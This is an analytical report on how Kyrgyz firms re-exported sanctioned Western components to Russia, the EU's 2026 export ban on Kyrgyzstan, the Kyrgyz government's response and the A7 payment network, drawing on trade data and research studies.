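Kyrgyzstan's security service, the State Committee for National Security, denied in July 2023 that any state body or state company had helped Russia evade sanctions. It accepted that private firms might have done so, perhaps without knowing who would end up using their goods, and opened an investigation. The head of the cabinet, Akylbek Japarov, promised further measures to stop sanctioned goods from crossing the border.

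In *Between Two Fires*, an article published by the Central Asian news and analysis organisation CABAR, the economist Kubanychbek Idinov argued that recorded trade had grown because electronic invoices and other reforms made more of it visible. Better records could explain part of the rise in total exports, but they do not explain why all four firms sanctioned in July had opened between March and June 2022 and begun supplying Russia.

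Kyrgyzstan's published export data also became less detailed. From April 2023, its statistical committee used four-digit customs codes instead of ten-digit ones, CABAR reported, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Four-digit codes show total exports of integrated circuits but do not separate amplifiers from memory chips. They also combine the tantalum capacitors on the CHP list with capacitors that are not on it.

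Official export statistics can omit very large shipments. OCCRP found that they included none of the 661,000 detonators that the Kyrgyz factory Kas Impuls sent to Russia between January and April 2023, more than five times the number Kyrgyzstan had recorded sending in all of 2022. The buyer supplied explosives for mining and construction, so the shipments were not evidence of military use.

It is unclear whether the five firms listed by July 2023 continued trading. By June 2026, Kyrgyzstan was liquidating 50 companies at the request of Western governments, according to Kabar's *Kyrgyzstan undertakes liquidation of 50 legal entities* (2026), but the Kyrgyz government did not name any of them in its statement.

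Sanctions on individual firms may also have little effect on the total trade. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) found that short-lived companies, mostly in Hong Kong and China, handled much of Russia's chip supply. New ones appeared soon after the United States sanctioned the old ones. A Kyrgyz trader could also replace a sanctioned firm quickly, since RM Design and Development was shipping amplifiers within about two months of opening.

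Pressure on banks affects every trader who needs to make a payment. A US Treasury delegation visited Bishkek before Kyrgyzstan restricted payments for goods that never enter the country. According to a tax consultant cited in bne IntelliNews' *Payments decree orders Kyrgyzstan traders to guarantee booked imports are not heading for Russia*, the delegation threatened to cut the country off from dollar transactions and from SWIFT, the international bank messaging system.

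### Kyrgyzstan's share of priority goods

Russia imported $8.77 billion of CHP items between January and October 2023, according to Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*. The researchers, from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, used records of individual Russian imports under the 45 customs codes then on the list. They report a 10 percent fall from the pre-war monthly average, but their figures give a fall of about 16 percent, from $1.04 billion a month to $877 million.

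Kyrgyz firms sold $98 million of these goods, or 1.1 percent of the total. That made Kyrgyzstan the ninth-largest location of sellers. One Hong Kong company, Agu Information Technology, sold $159 million, more than all the recorded Kyrgyz sellers combined. The study also gives the places from which the goods travelled to Russia:

| Location | Value by seller | Share | Value by place of dispatch | Share |
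|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $3,328 million | 38.0% | $4,665 million | 53.2% |
| Hong Kong | $2,706 million | 30.9% | $1,992 million | 22.7% |
| Turkey | $604 million | 6.9% | $465 million | 5.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | $293 million | 3.3% | $442 million | 5.0% |
| Kyrgyzstan | $98 million | 1.1% | Not in the top ten; at most $75 million | At most 0.9% |

The two Kyrgyz figures are further evidence of direct delivery. If Kyrgyz firms sold $98 million of goods and no more than $75 million left from Kyrgyzstan, at least $23 million must have travelled to Russia from elsewhere. The same applies to a broader list of 485 detailed codes, which includes car parts and other components that the researchers considered critical to Russia's military industry. Kyrgyz firms sold $305 million of these goods, or 1.4 percent of Russia's $22.23 billion in imports. At most $250 million came from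 Kyrgyzstan, so at least $55 million came from other countries.

The true Kyrgyz share was probably higher than 1.1 percent. Bilousova and colleagues warn that their data omit some trade between Russia and other EAEU members, and so probably understate Central Asia's role. Most of the missing sales probably involved goods that physically passed through Kyrgyzstan, because these need no customs declaration when they enter Russia.

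Kazakhstan's recorded chip exports to Russia in 2022 were far larger than Kyrgyzstan's, yet in the KSE data, Kyrgyz firms made more than half of all CHP sales by EAEU sellers. The discrepancy may arise because Kyrgyz firms relied more on direct delivery, which Kyrgyz export statistics miss.

The $98 million is 3.6 times the $27.2 million of electrical goods and electronics that Kyrgyzstan recorded exporting to Russia in 2022. The periods and product lists differ, and trade was growing in early 2023, but such a large gap suggests that Kyrgyz export statistics missed much of the trade.

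Kyrgyzstan would remain a small supplier even if many sales went unrecorded. To reach a 5 percent share, its firms would have needed about $360 million in unrecorded sales over the ten months, more than three and a half times the recorded amount. Their share of the supply of particular components could have been much higher.

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, extended the KSE analysis to the whole of 2023 and to the 50-code version of the list. It put Russia's imports of CHP items that year at $12.5 billion, or about $1.04 billion a month, close to the pre-war average of $1.08 billion. Products from companies based in the countries imposing export controls made up 40.3 percent of the total, although those countries directly shipped only 5.7 percent.

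Mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates shipped 85.5 percent. All other countries, including Kyrgyzstan, shipped 8.8 percent, or about $1.1 billion. The paper gives no separate Kyrgyz share, and according to the paper, the data do not fully cover Kyrgyz trade with Russia. It shares authors and a data source with the earlier study, so the two are not independent.

### Kyrgyzstan's share of chips

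For integrated circuits alone, the estimated share depends on whose records are used. Kossek and Stewart compared exporting countries' figures with Russian customs data for the four chip codes in Tier 1 of the CHP list. The exporters' figures show that a group of transshipment countries sold Russia almost no chips before the war and nearly $10 million worth in February 2023, the peak month. Russian customs data for early to mid-2023 show total chip imports of about $200 million a month, so the group's peak was equivalent to about 5 percent of that total.

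The article gives no separate value for Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyz firms' recorded chip exports to Russia averaged $1.2 million a month in January and February 2023, about an eighth of the group's peak and 0.6 percent of Russia's monthly imports. This figure is best treated as a minimum because Kyrgyz statistics have gaps.

The Kyrgyz share looks larger when measured against the total reported by exporting countries. Before the war, those countries reported selling Russia roughly $80 million to $100 million of these chips a month, and in 2022 and 2023 the total was a third to a half of that. $1.2 million would be about 2 to 4 percent of the lower total. But the exporters' total appears to miss most of the chips that Russia received. The Bruegel paper's figure of $2.3 billion for Tier 1 imports in 2023, or about $190 million a month, is much closer to the Russian customs data that Kossek and Stewart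 used.

Because prices rose, the dollar values overstate how many chips Russia obtained. In the Russian data, the value of Tier 1 imports rose above its pre-war level while their weight fell slightly.

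## Renewed growth, the EU export ban and Kyrgyzstan's response, 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2026, the EU banned its companies from exporting two types of equipment to Kyrgyzstan. Western governments had already sanctioned individual Kyrgyz firms and banks, but this was the first time the EU had restricted sales to a whole country because of goods re-exported to Russia.

### The anti-circumvention tool

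In 2023, the EU created its anti-circumvention tool, which allows it to ban exports of chosen goods to a third country that fails to stop them reaching Russia. Sanctions on a company require evidence about that company. The tool, however, lets the EU ban a category of exports without proving that anyone broke the rules on purpose, according to RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*. All 27 member states must agree. Hungary held up the package containing the ban until Viktor Orban's government lost the election in mid-April, according to *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026).

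The ban, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), covers machining centres (CN 8457 10), which cut and shape metal, and equipment for transmitting voice, images and data (CN 8517 62), including switches and routers. The Council cited the military use of the machining centres in weapons production and of the transmission equipment in field communications and drone telemetry. Both codes are on the CHP list. Integrated circuits are too, but the ban does not cover them, so a German distributor may still sell amplifier chips to a firm in Bishkek if the chips are not bound for Russia.

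EU customs officers can enforce the ban before the goods leave Europe, so it also works against the paper route. But a trader could declare Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan as the destination instead, and a Chinese manufacturer can still sell the same types of equipment to Kyrgyzstan.

### What the EU's percentages mean

The Council based its decision partly on trade data for the first ten months of 2025, when Kyrgyzstan's imports of CHP items from the EU were almost 800 percent higher than before the war and its exports of these items to Russia were 1,200 percent higher.

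Several press reports got these figures wrong. The sanctions-data company Kharon described them as an eight-fold and a 12-fold surge, as if "800 percent higher" meant eight times as high. RFE/RL, working from a draft, applied both percentages only to the two banned products, but the adopted regulation applies them to all CHP items. Thompson applied them to dual-use goods in general, a much broader category.

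The Council did not define the pre-war period or give sums in euros, so the percentages do not show how large the trade was. It also gave no separate figures for machining centres or transmission equipment, although it cited high imports of "such items" as evidence of circumvention. The export figure covers CHP items from any country, so some of the goods that Kyrgyz firms sent to Russia may have been Chinese.

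Comparing exports with their pre-war level also cannot show whether trade grew in 2025, since exports could have reached thirteen times that level in 2023 and stayed there. Two other sources point to renewed growth. In Bishkek in February 2026, David O'Sullivan, the EU's special envoy for sanctions, described a sharp increase over the past year in exports of machine tools and radio equipment, according to 24.kg's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*. A report by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington watchdog group, found that exports of "some" CHP items from Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026), which summarised the findings, gave no values for Kyrgyzstan.

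### Recorded exports in 2025

Kyrgyzstan's recorded exports of electrical goods and electronics to Russia were $32.62 million in 2025, according to UN Comtrade data in Trading Economics' *Kyrgyzstan Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Russia*. That is about 20 percent more than the $27.2 million recorded in 2022 and about five times the 2021 value. Most of the increase from the pre-war level had therefore happened by the end of 2022.

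Integrated circuits made up $2.04 million of the 2025 total, roughly three times the 2022 value but less than the $2.4 million that Kyrgyz firms recorded in January and February 2023 alone. The monthly average fell from $1.2 million in those two months to $170,000 in 2025. Either the chip trade shrank, or traders reported less of it after the United States began sanctioning Kyrgyz firms.

In the same data, recorded exports of transmission equipment, one of the banned products, were at most $4.18 million. That was the total for the broader heading of telephone apparatus, which also covers phones. The electrical figures do not include machining centres, which belong to a different chapter of the customs code.

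Many of the other electrical goods have no obvious military use, including $3.02 million of electric heaters and similar appliances and $2.39 million of hand-held power tools. Without these two groups, at most $27 million of the recorded electrical exports could have been CHP items. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of the $12.5 billion of CHP items that Russia imported from all countries in 2023. The comparison is rough because the years and product lists differ, and it excludes unreported trade.

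### The gap in trade with China

Unreported trade could be very large. China recorded nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan in 2025, while Kyrgyzstan recorded $4.8 billion of imports from China, about 22% of that amount, according to Kharon. Freight and insurance costs should have made the import figure slightly higher than the export figure.

The Chinese figure equals about $3,100 of goods per resident of Kyrgyzstan, which is hard to explain by local demand. A Foreign Policy Research Institute report quoted by Kharon argued that both figures were probably wrong, that the true value lay between them, and that the Kyrgyz government was trying to hide smuggling into Russia.

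Another possible explanation is that importers declared low values to Kyrgyz customs to save on duty and tax, in which case the goods arrived but the records understate their worth. Some consignments recorded as going to Kyrgyzstan may have gone to Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. Chinese exporters can also have reasons to overstate sales, such as claiming larger tax refunds. None of these explanations requires the Kyrgyz government to be hiding anything. The figures for a single year also do not show how much of the gap existed before the war.

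Whatever the cause, most of the missing $17 billion cannot have been chips. Russia imported about $2.3 billion of Tier 1 integrated circuits from the whole world in 2023. The gap is more than seven times that amount, and it also exceeds Russia's imports of all CHP items that year. The two totals cover all merchandise, so they do not show which goods were missing. Chinese firms also had less need than European ones to ship through a third country, since China has not adopted the Western bans.

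If chips bound for Russia made up even one percent of the gap, they would be worth about $170 million, more than 80 times Kyrgyzstan's recorded chip exports to Russia in 2025. The trade totals neither support nor rule out such a figure.

### Other routes to Russia

*The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, a 2026 ifo Institute paper by Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, examines how European goods reached Russia through third countries. It uses Russian customs declarations for 42 categories of military-related goods that had repeatedly turned up in Russian weapons, according to Ткаченко's *Third countries as transit points*. Turkey accounted for 36 percent of the indirect trade, China 23 percent, Hong Kong 16 percent and the United Arab Emirates 10 percent. All other countries, including Kyrgyzstan, made up the remaining 15 percent.

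The researchers found that indirect exports ranged from 13 to 24 percent of the pre-war level between September 2022 and January 2024, and were about 6 percent in the last three months of 2024. The paper's summary puts them at 8 percent after enforcement tightened in early 2024. If all the other countries together still had a 15 percent share in late 2024, their trade was worth about 0.9 percent of what the EU had sold to Russia before the war. Scheckenhofer and colleagues estimated that the bans raised the cost of the trade by only 19 percent, far less than a fully enforced ban would have.

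In *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*, De La Feld (2026) presented the 6 percent as the current rate and the Turkish share as a share of the European equipment held by the Russian army. However, the data end in 2024 and measure imports, not what the army holds. They therefore cannot confirm or contradict the EU's figures for Kyrgyzstan in 2025. They probably also understate the Kyrgyz share in earlier years, because they come from customs declarations. The researchers treat their estimates as a lower limit because they exclude smuggled and falsely described goods.

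Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, brought the picture closer to the present with figures reported by exporting countries. China now accounts for about 75 percent of reported CHP exports to Russia, and Hong Kong is the largest source of Tier 1 chips. The text of the study does not mention Kyrgyzstan by name. Its figures for other suppliers give a sense of how small Kyrgyzstan's recorded sales are:

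| Exports to Russia | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits from Kyrgyzstan | All of 2025 | $2.04 million |
| All electrical goods and electronics from Kyrgyzstan | All of 2025 | $32.62 million |
| Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands | Typical month in 2021 | about $20 million |
| CHP items from Thailand | February 2025 | $32 million |
| Tier 3.A items from India | August 2024 | $137 million |

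Thailand reported almost as much in one month as Kyrgyzstan did in a year, and the Thai figure includes only CHP items.

Risinger and colleagues found that Russia's CHP imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. This is hard to reconcile with earlier research by Hilgenstock and others, who found in Russian customs records that these imports had nearly recovered to pre-war levels in 2023. The findings probably differ because exporting countries miss or conceal part of the trade, and Risinger and colleagues warn that their method systematically undercounts it. Kazakhstan's data stop in February 2024, and the United Arab Emirates reports no product-level data. The percentages for China and Hong Kong are therefore shares of reported trade only.

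The Indian case suggests outside pressure can work quickly. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for sensitive goods bound for Russia. India's monthly Tier 3.A exports to Russia fell from $137 million in August to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues report similar American warnings and changes in behaviour in Central Asia. In those cases the US threatened banks with secondary sanctions, which affect payments for every product, whereas the EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan covers two customs codes.

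### The dispute between Brussels and Bishkek

In February, O'Sullivan told reporters in Bishkek that the EU wanted Kyrgyzstan to prevent the re-export of certain European goods, but was not asking it to adopt EU sanctions or stop trading with Russia. He said these goods made up a tiny share of Kyrgyz trade and that Kyrgyzstan neither produced nor used them, so stopping the trade would cost the country nothing. He added that even small quantities of cheap components could go into drones and missiles.

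His argument applies better to machining centres than to routers. Kyrgyz offices and telephone companies need network equipment, and some of what they buy falls under the banned code. The claim that the trade has no economic value for Kyrgyzstan also leaves out the traders' profits, though these are probably small relative to the national economy.

Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy chairman of the Kyrgyz cabinet, told RFE/RL that percentage growth could mislead when the starting volumes were very low. Recorded chip exports did start from a low value, but that does not rebut O'Sullivan's point about small quantities.

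In an interview for The Insider's *Kyrgyzstan’s deputy PM denies plans to sue the EU*, Amangeldiev said that Kyrgyzstan "cannot meet their demands 100 percent" because it depends heavily on Russia, its main economic partner. He ruled out restrictions on traditional trade, which he called the basis of the country's economic security, but said that Kyrgyzstan would not let through goods used to make weapons. He acknowledged possible "deviations by private companies" and offered to revoke the registration of the firms responsible. He also said that Kyrgyzstan could not risk European sanctions because it had large investment projects with the EU.

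The Financial Times had quoted Amangeldiev as saying that Kyrgyzstan would be ready to go to court to challenge a decision on secondary sanctions. He told The Insider that this was a misunderstanding and that he had been talking about roughly €140 million of the Kyrgyz-Russian Development Fund's money, which is frozen at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository.

The two sides also disagree about whether the EU made its demands clear. Amangeldiev told the Financial Times that Brussels had not specified what Kyrgyzstan must do to avoid penalties, even though Bishkek had sent it a package of documents on its controls in February. The Council wrote in the April regulation that Kyrgyzstan had failed to adopt or enforce sufficient measures "despite multiple requests". These accounts could both be accurate, because O'Sullivan publicly asked that European goods stop reaching Russia but left the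 means to the Kyrgyz authorities. Amangeldiev said the two sides agreed after O'Sullivan's visit to draw up a concrete plan. The EU adopted the ban about two months later.

President Sadyr Japarov told the UN in September 2025 that Western sanctions on Kyrgyz entities were baseless and interfered in the country's internal affairs. He has also proposed an independent audit of Kyrgyz banks and pointed out that Europe and the United States still trade with Russia. Much of that trade is legal under Western law, so it is not equivalent to the re-export of banned goods. Bakyt Sydykov, then the economy minister, was more conciliatory in Washington in mid-April, when he said that Kyrgyzstan was doing all it could to respect the sanctions.

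### Company closures

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after the ban, the Kyrgyz justice ministry ordered the closure of 50 companies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued in *EU Anti-Circumvention Sanctions Spark Policy Change in Kyrgyzstan* (2026) that Western pressure had prompted the move, the first of its kind in Kyrgyzstan. The timing supports this, as does the ministry's statement, reported by The Times of Central Asia, that it wanted to protect the economy from possible secondary sanctions. Under a simplified procedure, the ministry can close a company after a formal request from other state bodies.

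The government did not name the firms. RFE/RL reported that Kyrgyz media described them as wholesale, transport and logistics businesses. In August the government announced the liquidation of 19 more companies, again without naming them, according to Радио Азаттык's *В Кыргызстане принудительно ликвидируют еще 19 компаний из-за санкционных рисков*. It announced another 16 liquidations in October, after officials had examined about 40 firms, according to K-News' *В Кыргызстане ликвидируют ещё 16 компаний из-за санкционных рисков* (2026).

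By 20 October, 52 companies had stopped operating, 57 were in forced liquidation and 25 were under review, according to economy ministry figures in BlackSeaNews' *У Киргизстані через ризик санкцій припинили роботу понад 50 компаній*. State-owned banks had closed more than 240 accounts. The first two categories total 109 companies, but the announcements in May, August and October covered only 85. Either the ministry counted some companies in both categories, or the authorities acted against others with less publicity.

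It is also unclear how many of the closed firms were already under Western sanctions. In July 2026, the headline of BlackSeaNews' *Кыргызстан начал ликвидацию компаний, включенных ЕС в пакет санкций против России* described the companies being liquidated as included in an EU sanctions package. But in June RFE/RL counted only 31 Kyrgyz companies under any Western sanctions, five of them banks. On that count, at most 26 of the 50 firms closed in May could have been under sanctions by June. The headline could be right about all 50 only if the EU listed the others in July.

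Without the closed companies' names, outsiders cannot check whether they handled electronics or whether their owners have opened new ones. Closing bank accounts could be a bigger obstacle than closing companies if banks also refuse to open new accounts for the same people. A fall in recorded exports to Russia would be weak evidence of success, because traders can stop reporting them. EU export data would be better evidence that the ban was working if they showed that sales of the two banned products to Kyrgyzstan had stopped without a matching rise in sales to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan or Armenia.

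### The A7 payment network

Western governments have also targeted the financial channels Russian buyers use to pay foreign suppliers. The best-known is A7, a payment company that the Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor founded in Russia and Kyrgyzstan with support from Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank with close ties to the defence industry. Its users can pay with A7A5, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep a steady value).

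In its April package, the EU sanctioned two Kyrgyz banks, Keremet Bank and Capital Bank of Central Asia, and TengriCoin, a Kyrgyz company whose Meer platform trades A7A5. In October, Sydykov, by then the president's special representative on sanctions, said Kyrgyzstan took Western concerns about A7 seriously and was working to stop such transactions.

RFE/RL's Kyrgyz service estimated that A7A5 transactions had reached $79 billion, more than 2,400 times Kyrgyzstan's recorded electrical exports to Russia in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because transaction totals count the same token each time it changes hands, and A7's customers can use it to pay for any goods or to move money.
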